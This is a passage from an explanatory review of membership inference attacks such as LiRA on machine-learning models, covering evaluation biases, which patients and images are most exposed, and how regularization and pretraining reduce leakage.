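The three invented patients from the description of LiRA illustrate this. Suppose the attacker flags anyone whose likelihood ratio is above 20. The unusual patient's IN and OUT curves are far apart, so a model that never trained on the record sometimes produces such a ratio by chance. The typical patient's curves almost coincide, so the ratio almost never gets that high. The middle columns below show the rates calculated from the bell curves.

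| Patient | FPR, one ratio threshold | TPR, one ratio threshold | FPR, rescaled scores | TPR, rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 0.70% | 58% | 0.24% | 44% |
| Erratic | 0.02% | 0.6% | 0.24% | 3.4% |
| Typical | 0.00% | 0.0% | 0.24% | 0.6% |
| Average | 0.24% | 20% | 0.24% | 16% |

A paper that pooled these patients would report a TPR of 20% at an FPR of 0.24%, but no individual patient has that FPR. The unusual patient, who contributes nearly all of the TPR, has an FPR three times the pooled figure.

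The last two columns show the remedy that Jälkö and colleagues propose. Before pooling, they rescale each record's logit-scaled confidence φ using its OUT models:

rescaled score = ±(φ − μ_out) / σ_out

The sign is positive if training on the record raises the confidence on average, and negative if it lowers it. After this step, as long as the OUT values follow a bell curve, every record's non-member scores follow the same bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so one threshold gives every record the same FPR. Offline LiRA already has this property. If the IN and OUT curves have the same spread, the rescaled score is also the best possible test for each record. Otherwise it loses some power, but the FPR is still the same for every record.

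Jälkö and colleagues checked this on ResNet-50 image classifiers fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and on TabPFN with the Adult census data. TabPFN is a pretrained network that classifies rows of a table after reading labeled examples. For reference, the researchers used 4,096 models to calculate a TPR for each record and averaged the results. Ordinary pooling gave a higher TPR than this average in every setting. Pooling the rescaled scores came close to it, even with 64 models.

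This comparison used an FPR of 1%. If half of the 4,096 models had not trained on a given record, an FPR of 0.1% would have meant about two false positives per record, too few to serve as a reference. The rescaling is therefore untested at 0.1% or 0.001%, where the tails of the bell curve matter more.

Ordinary pooling suits some purposes. An attacker who wants to find as many members as possible in a long list, for a fixed number of false accusations, does better with the single ratio threshold. Pooling also matches the membership game, in which the challenger picks the record at random. But a patient cannot learn from the pooled false-positive rate how likely the attack is to accuse them falsely. And when a developer compares two defenses, a difference in pooled TPR may come partly from a change in which records produce the false positives.

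### Training sets from one fixed collection

Jälkö and colleagues also found a bias that comes from how researchers train the models. Ideally, LiRA trains every shadow model on fresh records from the population. In practice, researchers have one dataset, such as the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and train each model on a random half of it. Any two models then share about half of their training records, so they resemble each other more than models trained on fresh data would.

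In the extreme case, every model would train on the whole collection, and differences in the data would add nothing to the spread. Between the extremes, sampling theory gives an approximate correction for N records chosen from a collection of N₊:

variance observed ≈ variance with fresh data × (1 − N/N₊)

With the usual half split, the factor is 0.5, so the standard deviations are about 71% of their correct size. The distance between the IN and OUT averages stays the same, so the two curves look better separated than they are.

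For the high-risk patient in the AUC example, the logit-scaled confidence averaged 5 in IN models and 2 in OUT models, with a standard deviation of 1. If these numbers come from half splits and all the variation is due to the data, the standard deviation would be 1.41 with fresh data.

| Measure | Half split | Fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for the patient | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 46% | 17% |
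| TPR at 0.001% FPR | 10% | 1.6% |

The bias is greatest at the low FPRs that matter most. The AUC hardly changes, but the TPR falls by almost two thirds at an FPR of 0.1% and by more than four fifths at 0.001%.

To measure the bias, Jälkö and colleagues trained each model on 1,000 records from a collection whose size they varied, so that each model used between 10% and 90% of it. They trained 2,048 models at each fraction and calculated the AUC for 100 records. They tested TabPFN on the Adult data and a vision transformer, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, whose last layer they retrained on PatchCamelyon, a dataset of tissue images. For comparison, they trained models on records from a much larger population. The larger the fraction, the more the uncorrected average AUC exceeded the AUC from these comparison models.

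Dividing the observed variances by 1 − N/N₊ brought the AUC back to the reference on the tissue images. On the census data, it made the records look safer than they were when the fraction was large. Some of the variation between models has nothing to do with the data, for example the random order of training batches, and a fixed collection does not reduce it. Jälkö and colleagues therefore split the variance in two:

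variance observed = (1 − N/N₊) × variance from the data + remaining variance

Training models at two different fractions gives two equations, which can be solved for both parts. For example, if the observed variance is 1.5 when the models use half the collection and 1.9 when they use a tenth, each part is 1. The proper variance is their sum, 2, while the simple correction gives 3. This version stayed closer to the reference on the census data, but it requires a second set of shadow models.

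The target models come from the same collection, so their scores need correcting too. The researcher multiplies each score's distance from the average of its own group, IN or OUT, by 1/√(1 − N/N₊). This requires knowing which records are members, so it is part of the evaluation, not the attack.

An earlier experiment by Carlini and colleagues could not have revealed what happens at a variance factor of 0.5, although its result seems to contradict the bias. They found that LiRA worked equally well on CINIC-10 whether or not the shadow models' data overlapped with the target's. Each model trained on 50,000 images from a collection of at least 220,000, so the variance factor was about 0.8 in both cases.

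It is unknown how much the bias inflates LiRA's best-known results, such as the 8.4% TPR on CIFAR-10, because Jälkö and colleagues tested only TabPFN and fine-tuned networks. The models behind LiRA's results used half splits, but they were trained from scratch, so random starting weights and batch order may account for much of their variation. The uncorrected figure is also the right one for an attacker who already knows the collection the developer drew the training set from. Attack-L is the extreme case, in which the attacker knows every other training record.

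### What a sound report contains

With 25,000 non-members, a single false positive is an FPR of 0.004%. Below that, the logarithmic ROC curve that Carlini and colleagues ask for only repeats the TPR at zero false positives. Jälkö and colleagues recommend at least the simple variance correction for any attack that uses shadow models, and rescaling before pooling. Adding these to the counts and intervals gives a short list, filled in here for LiRA on one CIFAR-10 target at an FPR of 0.1%.

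| What to report | LiRA on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| ROC curve | logarithmic axes, from an FPR of 0.004% upward |
| Counts | about 2,100 of 25,000 members and 25 of 25,000 non-members flagged |
| 95% intervals | TPR 8.1% to 8.8%, FPR 0.065% to 0.148% |
| Choice of threshold | on the target's own scores, for the highest TPR at the chosen FPR |
| Averaged over | all images, so the FPR of a single image may be much higher or lower |
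| Source of the training sets | random halves of one collection, with no variance correction |

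## Which records are most exposed?

At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA finds about 8% of the members of a CIFAR-10 training set. It works best on records that a model classifies correctly only because it trained on them. Researchers call these records memorized, and most of them are unusual or mislabeled.

### Why accurate models memorize

In 2020 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that, for many kinds of data, a model cannot reach the best possible accuracy without memorization.

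The argument concerns data with a long tail, meaning a few common types of record and many rare ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenth of the hospital's patients belong to 2,000 rare types, each making up one patient in 20,000. In a training set of 10,000 patients, about 600 of these types appear exactly once. For each of these types, the model has only one patient from which to learn to predict the next one's stay, so it has to memorize that patient. The 600 types make up 3% of future patients, so a model that ignored them could lose up to 3 percentage points of accuracy.

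Some one-off patients' records are useless for prediction, because they contain errors or because no similar patient will come again. The training algorithm can't distinguish these records from the useful ones. But memorizing a useless record does little harm, since it changes predictions only for similar patients, who hardly ever appear. The most accurate approach is therefore to memorize every one-off record.

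The benefit of memorizing rare types depends on how rare they are. If the same tenth of patients fell into two million types, about 1,000 types would appear once in the training set, but they would account for only 0.005% of future patients, so memorizing them would gain almost nothing.

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang then measured memorization in neural networks. They trained many networks on random subsets of a dataset, so that for each record some networks had trained on it and others had not. A record's memorization score is:

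Pr(correct | trained with the record) − Pr(correct | trained without it)

If 95% of the IN models but only 15% of the OUT models predict a patient's stay correctly, the score is 0.80. For this patient, the score equals the TPR minus the FPR of an attack that labels a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly.

### Planting unusual images

Carlini and colleagues tested whether unusual records are easier to attack by adding 1,000 of them to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They trained shadow models on the enlarged collection and scored each added image by the distance between its IN and OUT distributions:

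d = |μ_in − μ_out| / (σ_in + σ_out)

The three invented patients in the description of LiRA have d values of 1.33 (unusual), 0.5 (erratic) and 0.17 (typical). When the two standard deviations are equal, a record's AUC is Φ(√2 × d), which gives 0.97, 0.76 and 0.59 respectively.

The researchers repeated this with several kinds of image.

| Images | Labels | Distance between IN and OUT |
|---|---|---|
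| Ordinary CIFAR-10 images, for comparison | correct | close to zero |
| ImageNet photographs of the same ten kinds of object | correct | somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-100 images, which show other objects | random | higher still |
| CIFAR-10 test images | random, so mostly wrong | highest |

An OUT model isn't confident in any class for a CIFAR-100 image, so it gives the random label a low probability. It confidently classifies a picture of a ship mislabeled "frog" as a ship, so it gives "frog" almost no probability. An IN model has learned the wrong label, so IN and OUT models differ most in their confidence on mislabeled images. In the hospital example, a patient whose length of stay a clerk entered wrongly would probably be among the easiest to identify as part of the training data.

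These images were unusual by design, and Carlini and colleagues did not try to explain all the differences between natural ones.

### Which patients are exposed

*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* looks for exposed records in seven real medical datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 chest findings |
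| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | 14 chest findings |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | breast density |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency records | 201,213 | hospital admission |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms | 18,869 | heart conditions |
| FairVision | 28,542 eye images | 28,542 | eye diseases |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin images | unknown | benign, malignant or no growth |

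The main networks were small, with about 1.5 million weights, and Knolle and colleagues took steps to limit overfitting. For each dataset, they calculated every record's AUC from 200 models. A patient's score is the highest AUC among that patient's records, since identifying one record is enough to reveal that the patient was in the data. Each model trained on all of a patient's records or none. When they split the data by record, they underestimated the risk for patients with several similar records, presumably because many models trained without a given record had trained on a near-copy of it.

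Taking the highest of several AUC estimates biases the score upward, but not by much here. With 100 IN and 100 OUT models, an AUC of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04. If a woman had 18 mammograms that leaked nothing, her highest AUC would be about 0.58 on average, far below the near-perfect scores of the most exposed patients.

Every dataset had a small group of highly exposed patients, and the size of this group depended heavily on the model. On the skin images, where the researchers treated every image as a separate patient, they counted the patients with an AUC of at least 0.95:

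| Model | Patients with an AUC of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|
| Small residual network | none |
| Larger residual network | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer, 64-pixel images | 1 in 1,000 |
| Vision transformer, 128-pixel images | 1 in 10 |

Knolle and colleagues attribute the trend to model size, but the last and largest jump came from giving the same type of network larger images. The bias that Jälkö and colleagues found in half splits also applies. If all the variation between models came from the data, a measured AUC of 0.95 would correspond to a true AUC of about 0.88. Correcting for this bias would lower the counts, but the bias could not explain a hundredfold difference between two models evaluated in the same way.

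On the skin images, the more exposed models were also much better at diagnosis, as Feldman's argument predicts. On the CheXpert X-rays, exposure also rose with model size, but the vision transformers were less accurate than the residual networks. Memorization may be necessary for the best accuracy, but a model can also memorize a lot without becoming more accurate.

Knolle and colleagues then compared the makeup of the 1% of records with the highest AUCs in each dataset to that of the whole dataset. The last column below is calculated from the change in each group's share. If a group's share is twice as large in the top 1% as in the whole dataset, its records are twice as likely as average to be in the top 1%.

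| Group | Dataset | Change in the group's share | Chance that one of its records is in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious tumor findings | EMBED | +1,179% | 12.8% |
| Extremely dense breasts | EMBED | +755% | 8.6% |
| Almost entirely fatty breasts | EMBED | +90% | 1.9% |
| Benign tumor findings | EMBED | +60% | 1.6% |
| Patients on Medicaid, US public insurance for people on low incomes | MIMIC-IV-ED | +126% | 2.3% |
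| Black patients | MIMIC-IV-ED | +31% | 1.3% |
| Patients with cancer | MIMIC-IV-ED | +18% | 1.2% |

The mammogram models learned to predict breast density, and their training labels did not include tumors. Women with suspicious findings were still almost 13 times as likely as average to be in the most exposed 1%, probably because their images look unusual.

The most overrepresented groups in the top 1% mostly made up less than 20% of their dataset. Across all comparisons, the correlation between group size and overrepresentation was weak to moderate, so size is only part of the explanation. Groups also overlap, and in the mammogram data, differences between racial groups probably reflect differences in breast density.

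An attacker may be able to exploit this with only part of a record. In the emergency data, some patients kept high scores when the attacker knew only 20 of the 64 features, such as age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. In the heart data, some patients kept high scores when the attacker had only one of the electrocardiogram's 12 leads. The employer in the hospital example, who has only the results of a company medical, is in a similar position.

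The attacker may not have to train shadow models. Knolle and colleagues ran RMIA against two public chest X-ray models, using a third public model as the only shadow model, and got AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65 over all records. But the members came from one hospital's data and the non-members from another's, so the attack may partly have been distinguishing between the hospitals.

### How much do similar records help?

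A record should be less exposed if the training set contains many similar records. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Ito and colleagues, 2024) measures the size of this effect for image classifiers that start from a pretrained network.

A record is less exposed when the training set is larger, as in the example of the hospital that predicts the average stay for everyone. Suppose stays average ten days with a standard deviation of three, and the attacker is testing a patient who stayed fifteen. In a training set of 100 patients, this patient raises the average by 5/100, or 0.05 days. But the average also varies between random training sets, with a standard deviation of 3/√100, or 0.3 days, so the patient's effect is a sixth of the noise. With 400 patients, the effect falls to 0.0125 days and the noise to 0.15, a ratio of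 one to twelve.

In general, the signal shrinks in proportion to 1/S and the noise in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of records, so their ratio shrinks as 1/√S. Tobaben and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a simple classifier that compares each record with the average of its class. With S now the number of examples per class, and S large, LiRA's success at a fixed FPR follows a power law:

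log(TPR − FPR) ≈ −½ log S + constant

Quadrupling the number of examples therefore halves the attack's advantage over guessing. To check this on real images, they retrained the last layer of a pretrained vision transformer on six datasets and attacked it with LiRA. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% for four of the datasets.

| Dataset (classes) | Fewest examples per class | TPR | Most examples per class | TPR |
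|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCamelyon, tissue images (2) | 256 | 3.2% | 65,536 | 0.2% |
| EuroSAT, satellite images (10) | 8 | 40.8% | 512 | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 8 | 46.0% | 2,048 | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 16 | 32.4% | 128 | 11.4% |

The fitted exponent was −0.51 at an FPR of 10%, close to the predicted −0.5, and −0.63 at an FPR of 0.1%. Doubling the number of examples per class cut TPR minus FPR by about a third at the lower FPR. The fall is steeper at the lower FPR because the formula holds only when the signal is small compared with the noise. With few examples per class, it underestimates the attack's success, especially at low FPRs. For a given number of examples per class, models with more classes leaked more.

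Adding training data protected the most exposed record much less than it protected other records. On the tissue images, Tobaben and colleagues calculated a TPR for each record. The exponents for high quantiles of these TPRs were between −0.48 and −0.57, but for the highest TPR it was only −0.27. At that rate, halving the attack's advantage takes about 13 times as many examples. At an FPR of 10%, the fitted curves reach a TPR of 27% with 160 examples per class for the average record and about seven million for the most exposed one.

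The seven million figure is an extrapolation to a hundred times more data than the experiments used. The slow decline may also be partly noise, because each record's TPR is estimated from about 130 models, and the highest of many thousands of noisy estimates stays high even if no record is really exposed. But a long tail of unusual records would also slow the decline, since adding a thousand images of healthy tissue does little to protect an image that resembles none of them.

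The power law does not carry over to models trained from scratch. For CIFAR-10 with 2,500 examples per class, the fitted formula predicts a TPR of about 1.1% at an FPR of 0.1%, but LiRA reached 8.4%. For CIFAR-100 with 250 per class, it predicts about 8.5%, but LiRA reached 27.6%. Tobaben and colleagues suggest that LiRA's extra queries on altered images may explain part of the gap. But with a single query per image, LiRA still reached 5.6% on CIFAR-10, about five times the prediction. Their other explanation, that a network trained from scratch has to learn all its weights from the sensitive data, is more convincing. They also cite Feldman and Zhang's finding that fine-tuned networks memorize much less than networks trained from scratch.

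### Scores that need no retraining

All these measurements took hundreds of models. Dorseuil and colleagues propose a score that a developer can compute from the one model already trained. It estimates how much a record's loss would rise if the model had trained without it. For linear regression they give two versions, where e is the model's error on the record and h is the record's leverage:

- influence score = 2e²h
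- Newton score = 2e²h / (1 − h)

In the earlier example of five patients, the one who stayed fifteen days has an error of 4 and a leverage of 0.2. The loss on this patient is 16 with the patient in the training set and 25 without, so the true rise is 9. The influence score is 6.4 and the Newton score is 8. With 100 patients, both scores are very close to the true rise.

The last layer of most neural networks is linear, so Dorseuil and colleagues apply the same idea to that layer and treat the earlier ones as fixed. For a two-class classifier with confidence p, the influence score becomes h × (1 − p)/p. A record scores high if the last layer's inputs for it are unusual and the model's confidence on it is still low after training.

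They tested the scores against LiRA with 200 shadow models. For each dataset they took the 1% of training records on which LiRA succeeded most often, and checked how many were among the 5% with the highest scores. Random scores would catch 5% of them. These are the results for classifiers:

| Data and model | Caught by the loss alone | Caught by the Newton score |
|---|---|---|
| BloodMNIST blood-cell images, last layer retrained | 74% | 90% |
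| CIFAR-10, small network | 54% | 63% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 24% | 37% |
| SST-2 film-review sentences, whole network fine-tuned | 28% | 29% |
| SST-2, last layer retrained | 11% | 8% |

Computing the scores is 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training the shadow models, but the scores are too unreliable to show that a record is safe. On CIFAR-100, where each model trained on 25,000 images, the Newton score flags 1,250 images, including about 92 of the 250 that LiRA ranks as most exposed. A developer could use it to choose which records to audit first.

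The comparison also ranks records by LiRA's overall success rate, because the TPR at a low FPR is too noisy to measure for single records. A ranking by how confidently an attacker could identify each record may be somewhat different. The scores match RMIA's ranking less closely than they match LiRA's, but still more closely than the loss does.

Deleting the most exposed records does not solve the problem. Dorseuil and colleagues point out that deletion often exposes records that were safe before, a pattern that Nicholas Carlini and others named the privacy onion effect in 2022. If a hospital deletes the record of its only patient of a rare type, the next most unusual patient may become the most exposed.

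## Do the attacks work on well-trained models?

A developer who cannot protect people by deleting their records might try to train the model better. The attacks exploit the difference between a model's outputs on its training records and on new ones, and developers already want that difference to be small.

In 2021 Carlini and colleagues used LiRA to attack CIFAR-10 classifiers they had trained with different sizes, optimizers and data augmentation. Models with a larger generalization gap mostly leaked more. But some models with the same gap differed a hundredfold in TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, and the more accurate models tended to leak more. The gap also predicted leakage poorly across datasets. The CIFAR-10 models had a test accuracy of 90% and the ImageNet models 65%, yet at an FPR of 0.001% LiRA found 2.2% of members on CIFAR-10 and 0.85% on ImageNet.

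Later experiments suggest that a developer often doesn't have to choose between accuracy and privacy, at least for small image classifiers, although the earlier results on their own suggest otherwise.

### Stronger regularization

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Najeeb Jebreel and three co-authors argue that LiRA looked strong partly because the models under attack were overconfident about their training data. They compared three ways of training an image classifier:

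- The original recipe, from the LiRA paper, trains a network from scratch on images that the computer randomly flips, shifts and partly covers with a blank square.
- The regularized recipe replaces the blank square with rotations, color changes and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area. It also doubles the weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero, and adds dropout, which switches off a random 10% of units at each training step.
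- The pretrained recipe starts from a network already trained on ImageNet and continues for only five passes through the data, with still stronger dropout and weight decay.

For each recipe they trained 256 models and attacked each one using the other 255 as shadow models. They did the same with photographs of German traffic signs and with the shopping histories, where regularization meant 50% dropout and doubled weight decay. The table gives the results for online LiRA with a separate variance for each record. The loss ratio is the average test loss divided by the average training loss.

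| Data | Recipe | Test accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) | Loss ratio | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | original | 93.6% | 6.3 | 71 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | regularized | 94.1% | 4.7 | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | pretrained | 97.0% | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | original | 69.3% | 27.5 | 10.2 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | regularized | 68.2% | 11.5 | 1.5 | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | pretrained | 83.6% | 9.2 | 1.8 | 2.4% |
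| Traffic signs | original | 98.7% | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs | pretrained | 98.9% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| Shopping histories | original | 94.9% | 4.8 | 1.7 | 4.5% |
| Shopping histories | regularized | 93.2% | 3.5 | 1.2 | 0.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the TPR fell by a factor of 20 while test accuracy rose by more than three points. Offline LiRA did no better than guessing against the pretrained CIFAR-10 models. On the traffic signs, even online LiRA was close to guessing once the models were pretrained.

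On CIFAR-10, the drop is somewhat smaller if the attacker adapts LiRA to use one shared variance for all records. This version found 3.5% of members with the regularized recipe and 0.8% with the pretrained one. Sharing the variance did not help on CIFAR-100 or the shopping histories. The experiments used random halves of one collection, which may inflate all the TPRs.

Regularization alone sometimes lowered accuracy, by about one point on CIFAR-100 and almost two on the shopping histories. The large gains in accuracy came with pretraining, though they were partly due to switching to a better network. When the researchers pretrained the same ResNet-18 they had used for the other two CIFAR-10 recipes, its test accuracy was 95.1% and LiRA found 0.8% of members.

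The attack on the pretrained models looks only for CIFAR images, so the result gives no information about the privacy of the people or pictures in the pretraining set. Pretraining also protects less when data are scarce. Tobaben and colleagues prove a power law for both LiRA and RMIA in which exposure rises as the number of examples per class falls. The pretrained CIFAR-10 models here had about 2,500 examples per class.

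### Accuracy and the loss ratio

Accuracy measures only whether the model ranks the right class first, while LiRA uses the model's confidence in that class. With the original recipe, the average loss on CIFAR-10 was 0.003 for training images and 0.227 for test images, which correspond to confidences of 99.7% and 80%. With the regularized recipe, the confidences were 87% and 78%, so confidence fell much more on training images than on test images. The gap between training and test accuracy hardly reflects this change, narrowing only from 6.3 to 4.7 points.

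CutMix probably accounts for much of the effect. The model often trains on mixed images, such as a ship with a patch from a frog picture, labeled 70% ship and 30% frog, so it gains less from becoming certain about any single picture.

This also helps reconcile the results with those of Carlini and colleagues. In their experiments, larger networks leaked more, and larger networks are usually both more accurate and better at fitting individual images. But they also found that stronger data augmentation made models harder to attack. The newer experiments go much further in that direction. In one set, the researchers used the same Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 throughout and changed only the training. The TPRs are for online LiRA with a shared variance, at an FPR of 0.1%.

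| Training | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and shifts | 93.0% | 714 | 8.5% |
| Flips, shifts and blank squares | 93.8% | 26 | 5.9% |
| Flips, shifts, rotations, color changes and CutMix | 93.7% | 1.6 | 1.9% |
| The same, with 10% dropout and doubled weight decay | 93.2% | 1.4 | 1.2% |
| Flips, shifts and blank squares, with 50% dropout | 90.0% | 1.8 | 1.0% |
| Flips, shifts and blank squares, with 100 times the weight decay | 18.9% | 1.0 | 0.1% |

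The first four models have almost the same accuracy, but the first leaks seven times as much as the fourth. More dropout reduces the leak further but starts to lower accuracy. The last model doesn't leak because it has learned almost nothing, so a developer has to check the test accuracy along with the loss ratio.

Zhu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion theoretically. In their analysis, LiRA's advantage grows with the model's miscalibration, the mismatch between its confidence and how often it is right. But two equally miscalibrated models can leak different amounts of membership information. If the data are inherently unpredictable, a model has to spread its probability over several classes for members and non-members alike, which makes the two groups harder for an attacker to tell apart.

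Across 41 configurations, the correlation between the logarithm of the loss ratio and online LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 0.77. The ratio is a useful but rough warning sign that a developer can compute in minutes without training a shadow model. CIFAR-10 models with a ratio of 71 leaked less than CIFAR-100 models with a ratio of 10. The shopping model trained with the original recipe had a ratio of only 1.7, yet LiRA found 4.5% of its members, 45 times as many as guessing would. The ratio is also an average, so a low value cannot rule out a few badly exposed records.

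### Thresholds taken from shadow models

Most evaluations of LiRA choose the threshold using the target model's own scores, which an outsider can't do. Jebreel et al. therefore also tested an attacker who computes the right threshold for each of the 255 shadow models and applies the median of those thresholds to the target.

They aimed for an FPR of 0.001%. A threshold chosen on the target then allows no false positives among the 25,000 non-members, so the precision is 100% whatever the membership prior, but only because the researcher has looked at the answers. With the median threshold from the shadow models, the precision on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on how the developer trained the target:

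| Recipe | Members found | Precision, 1% prior | Precision, 10% prior | Precision with shared variance, 1% prior | Precision with shared variance, 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0% | 95% | 99% | 93% | 99% |
| Regularized | 0.2% | 67% | 91% | 80% | 97% |
| Pretrained | 0.08% | 49% | 71% | 59% | 84% |

The drop is real, but the figures need careful interpretation because each is an average of 256 precisions that vary widely. With the separate variances and a 1% prior, their standard deviation was 35 percentage points for the regularized models and 45 for the pretrained ones.

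Much of this spread comes from how few examples the attack flags. On an average regularized target, it finds about 56 of the 25,000 members. Its precision is 100% if it flags no non-members, but a single false positive, which is an FPR of 0.004%, lowers the precision to 36% at a 1% prior. For a pretrained target, where the attack finds about 21 members, one false positive lowers the precision to 18%. The averages of 67% and 49% therefore combine models with 100% precision and models with precision below 50%.

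A few bad cases also matter more than the averages suggest. For the regularized models, the FPR averaged 0.033%, with a standard deviation of 0.466%. A single target with an FPR of about 7.5%, among 255 with about 0.004%, would produce the same average and spread. The attack would wrongly flag about 1,900 people on that one model. Across all 256 models, only about 6% of the people flagged as members would be members at a 1% prior. Using a shared variance avoided such cases and raises that share to about three quarters.

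Jebreel and his co-authors seem to overstate the problem when they conclude that even an attacker with ample resources cannot set the threshold reliably without seeing the target's scores. An outsider can get scores by querying the target with fresh records, nearly all of which will be non-members, as the quantile-regression attack of Bertran and colleagues does. A few thousand such records would be enough to notice a target on which the attack flags 7.5% of non-members, though setting a threshold for an FPR of 0.001% takes hundreds of thousands.

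A looser threshold transfers better from shadow models to the target. At an intended FPR of 0.1%, the original models' actual FPR averaged 0.101%, and precision was the same as with a threshold chosen on the target. But at a 1% prior, precision was only 51% for the original models, 22% for the regularized ones and 5% for the pretrained ones.

### Does the attack find the same records twice?

To give extra protection to the most exposed people, a developer needs to know who they are. Jebreel and his co-authors repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with the regularized recipe, training 256 new models each time and changing only the random seed. They counted an image as flagged in a run if the attack, at an intended FPR of 0.001%, identified it as training data for at least one of the 128 models that had trained on it.

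Each run flagged about 1,550 images, and any two runs had about 950 of these in common. Across all 12 runs, the attack flagged 4,833 different images at least once, but only 367 of them (7.6%) every time. At an intended FPR of 0.1%, this share was 15%. Adding four runs with different batch sizes, augmentation, networks or pretraining lowered the share at the stricter rate to 2.5%.

The 7.6% sounds worse than it is, because an image counts only if all 12 runs flag it. An image with an independent 90% chance of being flagged in each run has only a 28% chance of being flagged in all 12. The lists also include many borderline images, because the attack had to catch an image in only one of 128 models. With a threshold of five models, 15% of the images were on every list.

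The overall ranking of images was more stable between runs than the list of the top 500. The researchers scored each image by the distance between its typical log likelihood ratio in models trained on it and in models not trained on it. The rank correlation between two runs was 0.83 over all 50,000 images. Any two runs shared about 330 of their 500 highest-ranked images, and most of the images that dropped out of one run's top 1% were still in its top 3%. Only four different images ranked first in the 12 runs. A developer can therefore use LiRA to find a group of images worth protecting, but should make the group larger than the number of people it is meant to cover.

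In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, Zhiqi Wang and colleagues kept the target model fixed and ran seven attacks six times each with new random seeds. At an FPR of 10%, the members found by two runs of the same attack overlapped by less than 40% on average. The only exception was the LOSS attack, which involves no randomness. Most of the variation came from how the attacker randomly split and shuffled the data, while the shadow models' starting weights had little effect. Results were more consistent for models that overfitted more, such as those for CIFAR-100.

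An attacker can use this disagreement, because a record flagged in every run is much more likely to be a member than a record flagged once. For LiRA, the loss-trajectory attack and the difficulty-calibration attack, the precision among records flagged in every run was over 95%, and most of the improvement came within six runs. But when each run had an FPR of 0.1%, most of the attacks consistently found fewer than ten members.

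An auditor who runs an attack only once, however, can miss people who are at risk. At an FPR of 1%, the loss-trajectory attack, the difficulty-calibration attack and Attack-R each found about five times as many members over many runs as in one. False positives also accumulate over the runs, so an auditor cannot treat every record on the combined list as exposed.

### Conditions for a real threat

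Three of the four researchers have gone further and questioned whether the attacks threaten anyone's privacy. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) examined 13 influential black-box attacks from 2017 to 2024, which other researchers had tested on 61 combinations of attack and dataset. They set five conditions that an attack must meet in full to count as a genuine threat.

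| Condition | How the review tests it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The attack could reveal a secret | The training set covers the whole population, no two records match what the attacker knows but differ in the secret value, and the attacker's knowledge is plausible | No dataset covers its population |
| The target is not overfitted | Training accuracy is at most 10 points above test accuracy | 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information |
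| The target is competitive | Test accuracy is within 5% of the best published result | 12 of 50 |
| The attack is reliable | Precision is at least 95% at a membership prior of 10% | 16 of 61 |
| The attack is affordable | It needs at most one extra model and a moderate number of queries | 5 of 13 attacks |

No attack met the last four conditions together on any dataset. Two came close, both on MNIST. Long and colleagues' attack was reliable but needed 50 extra models, while Watson and colleagues' attack was computationally practical but not reliable. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that relying on these attacks to measure privacy leads developers to give up accuracy for protection they don't need, and that regulators could consider relaxing their requirements.

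The review is right that researchers often attacked poor models. Many early results come from classifiers that nobody would deploy, and the target model passed both tests in only 7 of the 37 combinations. The details of the conditions are harder to defend.

The test for overfitting uses accuracy, which the same researchers found inadequate in their experiments. The original CIFAR-10 models pass with an accuracy gap of 6.3 points, although their loss ratio was 71. The test for competitiveness has the opposite problem, because it rejects the regularized model from their own experiments, which they present as good practice. The best published accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 99.5%, so a model needs 94.5% to pass, and the regularized model reached 94.1%.

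That same model is a counterexample to the claim that LiRA is unreliable against well-trained targets, at least by the review's own standard. With a shared variance and a threshold taken from shadow models, the attack averaged 97% precision at a 10% prior and found about 160 of the 25,000 members. The attack therefore meets the review's condition on reliability, and the model meets its condition on overfitting. The combination misses the condition on competitiveness by less than half a point and clearly fails only the condition on cost.

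Under the cost condition, any attack that needs several extra models counts as unaffordable, because the attacker then spends more on computing than the developer did. But an attacker cares about what the secret is worth, not what the developer spent. The test in European data protection law is likewise which means someone is reasonably likely to use, given their cost, the time needed and the available technology. Training and querying all 256 CIFAR-10 models took about 34 hours on a single consumer graphics card. The cost objection is much stronger for large models, because an attacker may be unable to train even one shadow model.

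The count of reliable attacks also depends on which results the original papers reported. LiRA counts as a failure on the shopping histories because the review used its TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. In the later experiments, which used a stricter threshold, its precision on that data was 99% at a 10% prior with the original recipe. But some of the 16 successes rest on very few identified members. The attack by Long and colleagues counts as reliable on MNIST for identifying one member, and the attack by Watson and colleagues counts as reliable on CIFAR-10 for identifying about three.

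### How certain does the attacker have to be?

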